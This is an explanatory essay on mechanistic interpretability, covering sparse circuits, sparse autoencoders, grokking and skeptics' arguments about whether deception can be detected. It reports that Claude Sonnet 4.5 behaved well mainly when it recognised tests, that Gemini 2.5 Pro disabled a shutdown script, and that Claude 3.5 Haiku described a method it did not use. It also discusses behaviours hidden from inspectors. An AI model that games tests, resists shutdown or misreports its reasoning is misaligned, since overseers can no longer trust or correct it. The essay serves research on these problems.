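Leo Gao, in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), argues that researchers should aim to understand networks fully. He compares this to fixing software with a debugger, which can expose many wrong assumptions at once, instead of printing one value at a time. He gives two main reasons. First, outward behaviour may not be enough to tell whether a model is scheming, or pursuing its own aims while appearing to cooperate. Second, future AI may differ a lot from today's, and a safety method is more likely to keep working, or to give warning before it fails, if people know why it works.

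Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make the connections themselves readable in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They trained small transformers on Python code, setting all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after each update. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections. They then wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model had to choose between two possible next tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of units that could still do it with every other unit fixed at its average activation.

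One task was to close a quotation with the same kind of mark, single or double, that opened it. In the circuit for this task, one neuron detects that a token is a quotation mark and another distinguishes single marks from double. An attention step then finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text, where the model outputs the matching mark. The circuit still worked without the rest of the model, and removing the circuit's few connections made the model fail. This is an explanation in the same sense as the one for the nine-number network, because it includes how the parts combine.

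Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than circuits in ordinary models with a similar prediction error. But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. Making the models larger improved the balance between ability and readability, but the team couldn't keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Kimi K3 has trillions of parameters, roughly 100,000 times as many. The paper has only early results on using sparse models to explain ordinary ones, which are the models people use.

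### Amodei's target

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, described the company's more modest goal of using interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. He compared the long-term goal to a brain scan that could diagnose even very advanced AI, and said he would bet on reaching it within five to ten years. He worried that this might be too late, because he thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027.

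Detecting a problem in a model is easier than explaining how the model works. Amodei described an exercise in which one team at Anthropic planted a fault in a model and other teams looked for it. Several teams found it, some with the help of interpretability tools. He also compared AI development to a bus that nobody can stop but that people can steer. Goodfire's *intentional design* gives a gloomier version, in which the driver looks into a fogged-up rear-view mirror and the steering wheel isn't properly connected.

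In November 2026, Anthropic published two studies that show how much progress towards the goal is possible with neurons alone. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, chose neurons in open models by what activates them and what they contribute to the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that researchers had put into models by fine-tuning. The audit compared each neuron with the same neuron before fine-tuning, so it wouldn't reveal a problem that was already in the original model.

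### Predictions for the next two years

The most immediate test is of the 90% estimate. inneratom-ai has announced a study in which it will label neurons itself. If Cammarata is right, people who decide in advance what counts as one job should get a similar share in models that Goodfire didn't choose, and weak activations should mostly be offshoots of the main job.

If good descriptions of neurons add up to an understanding of the model, researchers should also become able to replace every neuron in a layer, and then in several layers together, with simulations based on those descriptions, without a large loss of ability. If they fail at this but continue to succeed with single neurons, that would favour Hilton's side of the dispute.

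Gao told MIT Technology Review in 2025 that a fully interpretable model at the level of GPT-3, a 2020 language model, might be possible within a few years. That would require sparse models to grow by several orders of magnitude while their circuits stay readable, so progress by the end of 2028 should be easy to see.

Amodei's target is due first, within weeks or about a year depending on how one reads "by 2027". In a fair test, researchers would plant many kinds of faults in current models, including during their original training, and count how many an auditor finds using only the models' insides. The auditor should also examine models with no planted faults, because a method that flags every model would catch all the faulty ones and still be useless.

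## The view that models stay opaque despite full access

Although developers can read every weight, some people doubt that researchers will explain models in time for it to matter. Barez and colleagues use the term "interpretability gap" for the difference between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it, and warn that it may widen as models grow. Gao and Amodei hope that researchers will explain models in time.

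Doubters make four separate arguments. Soares thinks understanding will come, but in a dangerous order. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, and Laura Hiscott think a large model may have no explanation short enough for a person to grasp. Nanda thinks a search that finds no deception proves little. Computer scientists have proved that certain questions about networks are hard to answer even with all the weights.

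### More capable before safer

Soares, whose dispute with Pope began with the term "white box", thinks researchers could probably work out what goes on inside AIs, but he worries about what they would learn first. Someone who studies a model closely is likely to notice waste, such as two parts doing the same work, and can use this to design a better architecture. Soares expects many such improvements before anyone knows how to make an AI safe. Developers would then have to hold back from building stronger models just as building them became easier and cheaper.

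This is plausible because the two kinds of discovery need different evidence. An engineer who suspects that part of a model is redundant can remove it, retrain the model and compare the scores, without understanding the rest. But a theory of the model's motives has to hold in situations that haven't arisen yet. Soares points out that first theories often fail under new conditions, as Newton's mechanics did at very high energies. Physicists had time to find that error, but he thinks people may not get a second chance with an AI that can overpower them.

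In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, he still supports the research. He guesses that it is not yet close to making models much more capable, and thinks secrecy would slow the field's growth. But if the field succeeds enough to matter, he expects that researchers will have to work in private. He suggests a network of people from several organisations who promise not to use what they learn to build stronger models.

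One commenter on the post said that interpretability had no record of improving anything, and another knew of only two papers in which it had improved language models. Potts (2025) gives a longer list in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, to defend the field against the charge of uselessness. For example, the discovery of induction heads, attention components that continue a pattern from earlier in the text, led to better state space models, an alternative to transformers. On safety, Potts admits that he has no success story. When GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic in 2025, people noticed it from the model's behaviour and fixed it with better training and instructions, and as far as the public knows, they did not use circuits to do so.

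Potts's list therefore fits the order that Soares predicts, although the improvements he lists look small next to what developers have gained from more data and computing power. The best reply to Soares is that safety can benefit from partial understanding too. Finding one fault in a model doesn't require a theory of its motives, and soon after Potts wrote, Anthropic used a model's activations to correct a misleading safety test. But better tools would not refute Soares's argument, since he assumes that the tools will succeed, and a large advance would make the argument more pressing.

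### Terabytes and a paragraph

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, argue that researchers want an account of a huge model that is both detailed and short enough for a person to work with, and that these aims conflict. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, while a paragraph takes up less than a kilobyte, a ratio of more than five billion to one for Kimi K3.1 Pro. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, they say, a much simpler model might have done the same job.

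A short account would also leave out rare cases, where risks often arise. The article in AI Frontiers gives the example of Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. After months of work, researchers at DeepMind found a group of components that seemed to carry out one task. Those components did worse when the researchers slightly changed the format of the task, so other parts of the model must have been involved.

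Hendrycks and Hiscott compare AI models to the weather, which meteorologists predict without tracing every molecule. They recommend starting with patterns of activity across many neurons, an approach called representation engineering, and using these patterns to detect and change traits such as honesty. So they accept that researchers can learn something useful from activations, but they doubt explanations that start from single neurons and circuits.

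Hendrycks and Hiscott are right that no paragraph could determine what a model of this size outputs on every input. But something long can still be easy to understand. A telephone directory has no short summary, because no rule generates the numbers, yet anyone can see how it works and look up an entry. If much of a model's size comes from storing facts in a few standard ways, a short description of those methods and a searchable list of the contents would explain a lot. This would fail if the model's behaviour depended mainly on interactions among huge numbers of parts. Hendrycks and Hiscott think it does, and point out that models often keep most of their overall behaviour after researchers remove entire layers, which suggests that the organisation of the parts matters more than any one part.

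Three months later, Potts answered the general claim that the best models can't be explained. He wrote that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built, so they should be much easier to understand than living things. He pointed out that biologists are not deterred by the difficulty of understanding living things.

That is a good reason to try, but a weaker reason to expect success. People didn't design the learned algorithm, and determinism makes experiments easier to repeat but doesn't shorten the explanation. Biologists have also made much of their progress by explaining particular processes, such as how cells copy DNA, without a complete account of any animal. Potts himself says that current approaches to explanation might not be enough. He says that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risk, he would rely in the near term on large teams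 of people and AIs trying to make it misbehave, while investing in interpretability for the long term.

Much better tools would weaken this argument. A full explanation of a model might still be too long for anyone to read, but AI systems could search it and answer questions about it. People would then need a reason to trust those systems' answers.

### What a clean search is worth

Nanda used to believe that interpretability was the only realistic way to get highly reliable safeguards for powerful AI, because a deceptive model could produce whatever outputs people wanted to see but would have much more trouble faking the computation behind them. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, he argues that this reasoning applies a lower standard to interpretability than to behavioural tests. Interpretability tools have errors and miss things, and models seem to contain a "long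 tail" of special cases alongside their tidier parts. When researchers find no sign of deception, they can't easily tell whether there is none or they missed it. Nanda is more hopeful about using interpretability to show that a model *is* deceptive.

Some invented numbers show why the two results differ so much. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is deceptive, and that the search wrongly flags an honest model 1% of the time. Bayes's rule then gives the chance of deception after each result:

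| Chance that the search catches a deceptive model | Chance of deception if it finds nothing | Chance of deception if it finds something |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.2% | 53% |
| 50% | 5.3% | 85% |
| 90% | 1.1% | 91% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 92% |

Even the worst search in the table is worth running because a positive result raises the estimated chance of deception from 10% to more than 50%, though a negative result barely changes it.

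In practice nobody knows which row applies. Researchers can plant faults and count how many they find, but a real fault may differ from the planted ones. They also can't infer their chance of catching deception from the share of a model they can explain. They could explain 90% of it and still be in the top row if the deception depended on the other 10%, and Hilton thinks they understand far less than 90%.

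A commenter on Nanda's post suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out any deception in the rest. The model might lose little ability. Even if losses multiplied across 60 layers, keeping 99.9% at each layer would leave about 94% at the end.

Nanda replied that an explanation may carry more information than its labels suggest. A label might say that a feature stands for a topic, while the exact size of the feature's activation carries information that the label omits. Many rules that each make sense could also combine in unexpected ways. But he mainly doubted whether researchers could get anywhere near 99.9%. Another commenter said that the best explanations so far accounted for roughly 20–50% of the small parts of models they covered.

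Better tools would move researchers down the table, which would weaken Nanda's argument. He doubts that human researchers will ever reach the reliability needed for AI far smarter than people, but says he can't predict well what huge numbers of AIs doing the research could achieve.

### Smaller questions with checkable answers

In late 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced that it had stopped aiming for complete reverse engineering. Its essay *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* advises researchers to pick a "proxy task", which has a measurable result and stands in for a real safety problem, and to try the simplest methods first.

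The main example in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved 0% of the time in Anthropic's existing tests, but it had become better at recognising tests, and it behaved well when it recognised one. When researchers identified a direction in the activations associated with this recognition and subtracted it while the model ran, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. According to Nanda, this simple method was more effective than complex ones.

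The researchers needed to understand very little of Sonnet 4.5 to correct a false impression of safety. However, they only partly suppressed the model's recognition that it was being tested, so its rate of misbehavior outside tests may not be 8%.

Researchers can sometimes explain a model's behaviour without examining its activations. While working through a set of maths problems, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. Researchers read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was treating the instruction to finish the problems as conflicting with the instruction to allow the shutdown. When they added that shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied. The experiment supported an innocent explanation for this behaviour but didn't show that the model had no harmful aims elsewhere.

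*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that this approach selects for good scores instead of understanding. Methods that use a model's internals require more resources than methods that use only its outputs, but both compete on the same tasks, so an insight that doesn't improve a score may get no further support. Nanda's team acknowledges a related danger, giving the example of a lie detector that does well on a benchmark by catching only explicit admissions. The team also wants some researchers to continue open-ended science. For judging a particular model, though, a narrow question with a checkable answer is more useful than a general search for deception that finds nothing.

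### Why Rice's theorem doesn't settle it

People sometimes cite a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953 as proof that nobody can verify what an AI will do. The theorem is about properties of what a program computes, rather than of its code. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no single procedure can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether it has the property.

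If a checker could always determine whether a program ever prints "banana", it could also be used to determine whether any program ever finishes. For any program P, we can write a second program that runs P, discards P's output and then prints "banana". The second program prints "banana" if and only if P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine whether a program finishes for all programs, so no such checker can exist.

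The proof of Rice's theorem relies on programs that might run forever. A neural network does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each token and then stops. If its inputs and outputs also have a maximum length, there are finitely many cases, and in principle someone could run them all. A large language model has too many possible inputs to do this in practice, but that is a limit on computing time, whereas Rice's theorem concerns what no program can decide even with unlimited time. The theorem could apply to AI agents with unlimited running time and memory. Even then, it rules out only a method that works for every program. People can still prove things about a particular program, as they can for the nine-number network using the four-row table.

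### Hard questions about finite networks

Computer scientists study how the time needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. The class P contains yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of their size. NP contains those for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution that quickly. Most researchers believe P and NP differ, but nobody has proved it. A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for every problem in NP.

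Even a network whose every unit has a clear meaning can pose an NP-hard question. In the logic problem 3-SAT, each condition has three parts, such as "x1 is on, or x2 is off, or x3 is on", and the question is whether any setting of the inputs satisfies every condition. For this condition, give a network the hidden unit

u = max(0, 1 − x1 − (1 − x2) − x3)

With inputs of 0 or 1, u is 1 if the condition fails and 0 if it holds. The network has a similar unit for every other condition, and its output is max(0, 1 − the sum of these units). The output is 1 when all the conditions hold and 0 otherwise. Anyone can read the weights and say what each unit is for, but finding out whether the network ever outputs 1 means solving 3-SAT. With 100 inputs, testing every combination at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years.

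Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied how hard it is to find circuits in a neural network, such as the smallest set of units that can produce a given output on its own. They proved that many versions of this search are intractable, some even when an approximate answer is enough. Some less demanding searches are tractable. In an earlier talk about brain circuits, Adolfi and van Rooij argued that such problems remain hard even with a complete wiring map and full ability to observe and manipulate the circuit. AI developers have roughly this level of access to their models.

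It is also hard to find a few inputs that largely determine one of a network's decisions, whatever the other inputs are. *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions* (2019) proves that this problem is complete for NP^PP, a class that contains all of NP and probably much harder problems.

If a problem is NP-hard, no fast algorithm can solve it, assuming P differs from NP. The result about inputs follows from the same assumption. Adolfi and colleagues also ask whether the search becomes manageable when some feature of the network or circuit is small. Hardness results of this kind usually assume that the complexity classes FPT and W[1] differ.

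None of these assumptions is the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which said that 3-SAT needs exponential time. AI systems refuted that hypothesis in October 2026. The refutation removes one reason to believe that FPT and W[1] differ, because the hypothesis implied that they do. It also undermines any result that used the hypothesis to give a specific exponential running time. But a problem that takes less than exponential time can still be hard. If the number of steps grew like 2 to the power of the square root of the number of inputs, 100 inputs would take about a thousand steps, but 10,000 inputs would take as many steps as brute force takes for 100.

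All these proofs concern the worst case. They show that a fast method must fail on some networks, but their examples are networks constructed to encode a hard puzzle, which training may rarely produce. Training is also hard in the worst case. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved in 1988 that deciding whether any weights make a certain three-unit network fit a set of examples is NP-complete, yet gradient descent successfully trains models with trillions of weights.

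Researchers looking for circuits also use approximate methods. The method in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) requires computation that grows roughly with the square of the number of places researchers examine in the model. A fast method may still find the wrong circuit. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites evidence that another widely used method finds markedly different circuits when researchers paraphrase the prompts.

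The worst case matters more if someone wants a model to be hard to inspect. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some behaviours can provably be hidden even from an inspector who has every weight. Better tools would not remove this limit on methods that must work for every network, but the limit would not prevent researchers from understanding most of the networks that ordinary training produces.

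## Knowing how a model was trained and knowing what it learned

Developers know far more about how they trained a model than about how it works, but people on every side of the argument about access treat facts about training as facts about the finished model. A training run starts from data, an architecture, a score with a rule for updating the weights, and a random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the examples. Someone with a complete description of these and enough hardware could repeat the run and get the same trained weights. The description is therefore only as useful as the weights for explaining how the model computes its answers. Nobody wrote down the learned algorithm, which is the computation the model performs with those weights, so the description doesn't include it.

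People wrote the programs that train and run a network, but those programs would be the same if the network had learned something else. "We wrote the code" is therefore a common but mistaken reason for thinking we know what a network learned. Changing a single weight gave the nine-number network a different task without altering the program that multiplies and adds. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* makes the same point about Claude, which learned its own strategies during training.

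In the first stage of training, a language model is scored on how well it predicts the next word, and it produces its output one word at a time. It is therefore true that the model predicts the next word, but it doesn't follow that it "only" does so by a shallow method. A model could predict what comes after "36 + 59 =" from a stored table, by the method children learn at school, or in some other way. Anthropic found that when Claude writes rhyming verse, it picks the rhyme word first and then writes the line that leads to it.

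Someone who says "It was rewarded for helping, so it wants to help" is inferring a motive from a reward. Motives are hard to study, partly because people disagree about what counts as one. It is easier to see in arithmetic how the learned algorithm can differ from what the training would suggest.

### Addition on a clock face

Modular addition on a clock means adding the hours and subtracting 12 if the total is more than 12, so a meeting that starts at 10 and lasts three hours ends at 1. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to do this on a clock with 113 hours. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and kept the rest for testing.

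The network first memorised the training sums, so it soon got all of them right but did badly on unseen sums. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose to nearly 100%. A single run, with the same data, code and seed throughout, therefore produced two different algorithms, both of which got every training sum right.

Nanda and colleagues worked out the later algorithm from the weights and activations. The network places the numbers around a circle and turns addition into rotation. On an ordinary clock each hour is 30°, so 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The network represents each position by its cosine and sine, which are 0.5 and −0.87 for 10, and 0 and 1 for 3. It combines them using two identities from school trigonometry:

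cos(a + b) = cos a · cos b − sin a · sin b = 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87

sin(a + b) = sin a · cos b + cos a · sin b = −0.87 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

These are the cosine and sine of 30°, which is the position of 1. The network then scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the result. The right answer scores 1, but its neighbours on the clock score 0.87, which is uncomfortably close. Adding the scores from a second circle, on which each hour is 150°, separates them:

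| Possible answer | Score with 30° steps | Score with 150° steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 6 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 7 | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| 12 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |

The 113-hour network uses five such circles. When the researchers removed the five corresponding frequencies, its performance fell to chance, and when they removed all the others, it improved slightly. This is good evidence that the explanation matches what the network computes. But the training procedure contains only pairs of numbers, the right answers and a rule for reducing the error, with no circles or angles.

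### The Clock and the Pizza

A small change to the architecture can lead to a different method. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks to add on a clock with 59 hours. In some, which had ordinary attention, the network learned how much weight to give each number. In others, the researchers fixed the attention to weight both numbers equally. Both kinds got every sum right. With ordinary attention, the researchers found the trigonometric method, which they call the Clock. With fixed attention, they found a method nobody had described before, which they call the Pizza.

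The Pizza averages the two points instead of adding their angles, so the result is their midpoint, which lies inside the circle. For 10 and 3 on the ordinary clock, the midpoint is in the direction of 15°, half the angle of the right answer. For 7 and 6, which also add up to 1, it is in the opposite direction, 195°. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network can determine the answer from which pair of opposite slices contains the midpoint.

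The Clock has to multiply one input by the other, which attention makes possible. The Pizza needs only absolute values, each of which can be computed with two ReLU units, as in the small network that takes the difference between its inputs. But the Pizza is less reliable for numbers on opposite sides of the circle, such as 10 and 4 on a 12-hour clock, because their midpoint is at the centre, where all the slices meet. With 59 hours, no two numbers are exactly opposite, though some come close. The Pizza network got 32.8% of sums right when restricted to one circle. Using three circles raised this to 91.4%, because pairs that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

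Some researchers doubt that the Clock and the Pizza are two different algorithms. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, treat them as versions of a single, more abstract method, in which each unit responds to a group of answers that are close together on some circle, and combining several circles leaves only one answer. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, examined networks that Zhong and colleagues had released and found the Pizza's characteristic disc in the hidden units of the Clock network too. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally. Every network tested in *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) was a Clock by Zhong's measure, but that measure uses only the output scores, so it can't settle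 a dispute about hidden units.

In Marr's terms, part of the disagreement is about where the algorithm ends and the implementation begins. But even with every weight and every training detail of these tiny networks, researchers could not conclusively identify the algorithm, and they were still arguing about it two years later.

If networks trained on the same task all learned the same algorithm, it would be easier to infer from a network's training what it learned, because findings from analyzing one network would apply to the others. The random starting weights might affect only details. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) reports that these weights determine which circles a network uses.

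### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Large language models learn arithmetic while learning to predict text. In a 2025 article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced which features in Claude 3.5 Haiku led to its answer to 36 + 59. They found two parallel paths. On one, features for "about 36" and "about 60" lead to a feature for a sum near 92. The other finds only the last digit, using a memorised table that gives 5 for numbers ending in 6 and 9. Together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. The rough estimate can be off by as much as four without changing the answer.

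The last-digit feature is also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. In academic citations, for example, it helps predict the year of publication from a journal's volume number and the year the journal began. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for 9 plus 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected if the feature helps compute the year.

They then asked Haiku how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. The features behind the answer were the same as before, so the model hadn't switched to that method. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that it learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add in whatever way reduced its training error. If so, the training data are a better guide to how Haiku explains addition than to how it adds.

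*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that a model explains its answer in a separate computation after producing it, and that nothing guarantees this computation uses whatever determined the answer. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports that several studies have found explanations that systematically miss the factors behind a decision. An explanation can still be accurate, but checking it requires evidence from another source.

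Studies of other models also find that the models don't simply add the way children learn to, but not all of these studies find Haiku's method. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) found separate pathways for different digit positions in Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Gemma 2, even in models that read "147" as a single token. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) argue that three language models use a version of the Clock, with numbers arranged on a spiral.

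*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) examines how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February a few layers later. The obvious guess, that it rotates around a circle, was wrong, even though the model represents the months in a circle and small networks trained on modular addition do rotate around circles. When the researchers copied the relevant activations from month questions into ordinary sums, the model gave the predicted total, or that total plus 100, more than 60% of the time, and it never answered with a month. On questions it got wrong, such as twenty months after October, it had often found the right total and then failed to convert it.

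### Equal test scores, different models

Differences between learned algorithms matter in practice when they change behaviour. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training pipeline underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out test data. They trained models repeatedly with the same pipeline, in some cases changing only the random seed, and then ran stress tests on them. The tests included corrupted photographs and, for models that diagnose eye disease, retinal images from a type of camera missing from the training data. Models that scored nearly the same on the held-out data could differ much more on the stress tests.

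A hospital that bought one of these eye-disease models could know the data, architecture and score and still not know how well its copy would work with a new camera. Knowing the seed wouldn't help, because nobody can tell from a seed how the resulting model will behave. The hospital could instead test the model on images from the camera it planned to use, which wouldn't require understanding how the model works inside.

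Behavioural tests can't distinguish networks that give the same output for every input. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each takes the position of a pixel and outputs its colour, so the picture shows the network's output for every input. One network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing which ones would be parents of the next generation. The researchers trained the other by gradient descent to reproduce the finished skull.

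Each unit's activations also form a picture, so the researchers could see how both networks build up the skull. In the Picbreeder network, left–right symmetry appears early and lasts through the layers, and some single weights control recognisable features, such as whether the mouth is open or whether the skull winks. The network trained by gradient descent builds the two sides separately out of a patchwork, and changing its weights distorts the skull in ways with no obvious meaning. Although the two networks' outputs look the same, a designer who wanted to change the skull's expression would find the Picbreeder network far more useful.

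These networks came from very different search methods, so they don't show that one procedure can give two results. They also don't show whether large models are disorganised in the same way. Kumar and colleagues think they may be, and give an example from GPT-3, which could add up pencils, pens and erasers but gave a wrong total for chickens, ducks and geese. They take this as a sign that it had separate mechanisms for the same sum. The mistake could also have come from a shared adding mechanism that received the wrong numbers. Evidence from inside newer models points towards shared mechanisms, at least for addition. Feucht and colleagues found 28 neurons that Llama uses for months, weekdays, hours and plain sums, and Haiku uses the same last-digit feature for sums and citations.

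### What knowledge of training does predict

Developers can still infer a lot about a model from how it is trained. The average error in predicting text falls smoothly as models grow, so developers can estimate it before they pay for a large training run. But Nanda and colleagues point out that this smooth trend doesn't explain why performance on particular tasks sometimes jumps.

We can also use the training objective to predict biases, such as GPT-4's more accurate letter-counting when the answer was a common number, and invented facts. The sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" normally continues with a sport, so a model trained to continue text should name one even if it has no information about him. Haiku, used without its chat format, completed it with "pickleball". Developers train chat models to say they don't know instead, and Haiku did so in a chat.

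Someone who knew about both stages of training could have predicted both answers, but not how the model switches between them. Lindsey and colleagues found that features for "can't answer" are active by default in a chat and that familiar names suppress them. This helps explain an error that no one would expect from the training record alone. When they asked Haiku for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named a famous paper he didn't write. His name was apparently familiar enough to suppress the "can't answer" features even though the model hadn't learned the answer.

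Researchers can sometimes trace behaviour back to particular training data. Barez and colleagues survey methods that look for word-for-word matches between an output and the data, and methods that estimate how the weights would change if the data did. If a model repeats a false claim, finding the document it came from may be more useful than finding the neurons involved, since the developer can remove the document and retrain. Explaining how the model produces the claim is a separate task, which involves studying its circuits.

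Researchers can infer more from how a network was trained once they have analyzed the inner workings of many networks. Zhong and colleagues varied how much of the learned attention they kept and found a fairly sharp boundary between networks that mostly used the Pizza algorithm and networks that mostly used the Clock algorithm. Wider networks needed more attention to become Clocks. A researcher could often use these results to guess a network's method from its settings, but they cover only some of the networks. Only about a third of the one-layer transformers that learned the task perfectly arranged the numbers in circles at all. Nobody has comparable results for large language models.

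### The reward and what the model wants

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger and colleagues (2019) distinguish the objective used in training from an objective the trained network might have. Training searches for weights that score well on the training objective. The resulting network might itself search, comparing possible plans and choosing the one that does best by some standard. They call such a network a mesa-optimizer, and the standard it uses is a learned objective. But a network can also score well without searching, and they stress that a system isn't an optimizer just because its behaviour maximises some objective.

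Two networks could learn different ways to earn the same reward for parking a simulated car in a bay. One might have learned a set of reflexes, such as turning left when the kerb is at a certain angle, and have no objective of its own. The other might compare possible manoeuvres and choose the one that ends nearest the bay. Two networks that both search, but with different aims, could also earn the same reward, as in Marks's example of the overseers' happiness and the thumbs-up button.

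Someone who says "It was rewarded for helping, so it wants to help" assumes that the model has an objective and that the objective matches the reward. The training record doesn't establish either, though it is a reason to expect helpful behaviour in situations like those in training. The pessimistic claim that a model must have a hidden goal because an optimiser produced it is also an inference from the training procedure to the learned algorithm. Deciding between these views takes evidence about the trained model itself, from its behaviour in new situations or from its activations.

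## How much today's interpretability tools can read

Several tools turn a model's activations into something people can read. Sparse autoencoders list the concepts present at a single token, attribution graphs trace the steps behind a single answer, and two tools that Anthropic introduced in 2026 translate activations into words. Each tool leaves out part of the computation, which limits what a developer can conclude from it.

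### Three features in two activations

Sparse autoencoders rest on the hypothesis of superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units. Suppose a model has only two activations, which can be positive or negative, and has to store three features. It can give each feature a direction, with the directions 120° apart:

A = (1, 0)

B = (−0.5, 0.87)

C = (−0.5, −0.87)

When only A is present, the activations are 1 and 0. A later unit can test for a feature by multiplying each activation by the matching number in the feature's direction and adding the results. The sum is 1 for A's direction and −0.5 for B's and C's. A ReLU turns the negative sums into zero, so only the unit that tests for A responds. The same holds when only B or only C is present. Neither activation has a single meaning, since the first is positive for A and negative for both B and C.

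The scheme fails when too many features are present together. A and B together give (0.5, 0.87), and the tests for them return only 0.5 each. All three together cancel to (0, 0), the same result as when none is present. Superposition therefore suits features that rarely occur together, and most topics rarely appear in the same sentence.

A researcher who sees (0.5, 0.87) has to work out what it is made of. A + B fits, but so does 2A + 2B + C, because adding equal amounts of all three changes nothing. A sparse autoencoder settles such questions by preferring descriptions with little in them. It computes a strength, f, for each of its features by taking a weighted sum of the activations and applying a ReLU. It then multiplies each feature's direction by its strength and adds up the results to rebuild the activations. Training makes this total as small as possible:

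squared rebuilding error + λ × (f1 + f2 + f3 + …)

The constant λ sets how heavily training penalises feature strengths. Both descriptions above rebuild the activations perfectly, but the strengths add up to 2 for A + B and 5 for the other, so training favours A + B.

### What sparse autoencoders leave out

A sparse autoencoder takes in the activations at one token and outputs a list of active features. A person or another model then has to work out what each feature stands for, usually by reading the passages that activate it most.

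The rebuilt activations differ from the originals, and the difference can be important. In 2024, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4. When they ran GPT-4 on the rebuilt activations, it predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power, so the features were missing a lot of what GPT-4 uses.

The features also depend on chance. In 2025 Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained sparse autoencoders on the same data from Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed, and found that about 30% of the features were shared between runs. This low overlap suggests that the autoencoders were not simply discovering a fixed list of concepts inside the model. Barez and colleagues list this instability as a failure, along with features that never activate and features that duplicate one another.

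Even good features can be awkward to use. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them about grammar or particular words. A team there averaged the activations over a whole turn of conversation before training the autoencoder. In one test, a model had wrongly answered that 95 is the highest number below 100 without a 9. The ordinary autoencoder's strongest features were about numbers in general, while the averaged one's strongest feature was about wrong answers to number puzzles. An AI judge preferred the averaged features as a complete description of a turn 77% of the time. But they were worse for picking out one turn from ten, with 74% accuracy compared with 95% for the ordinary features, because averaging lost specific words.

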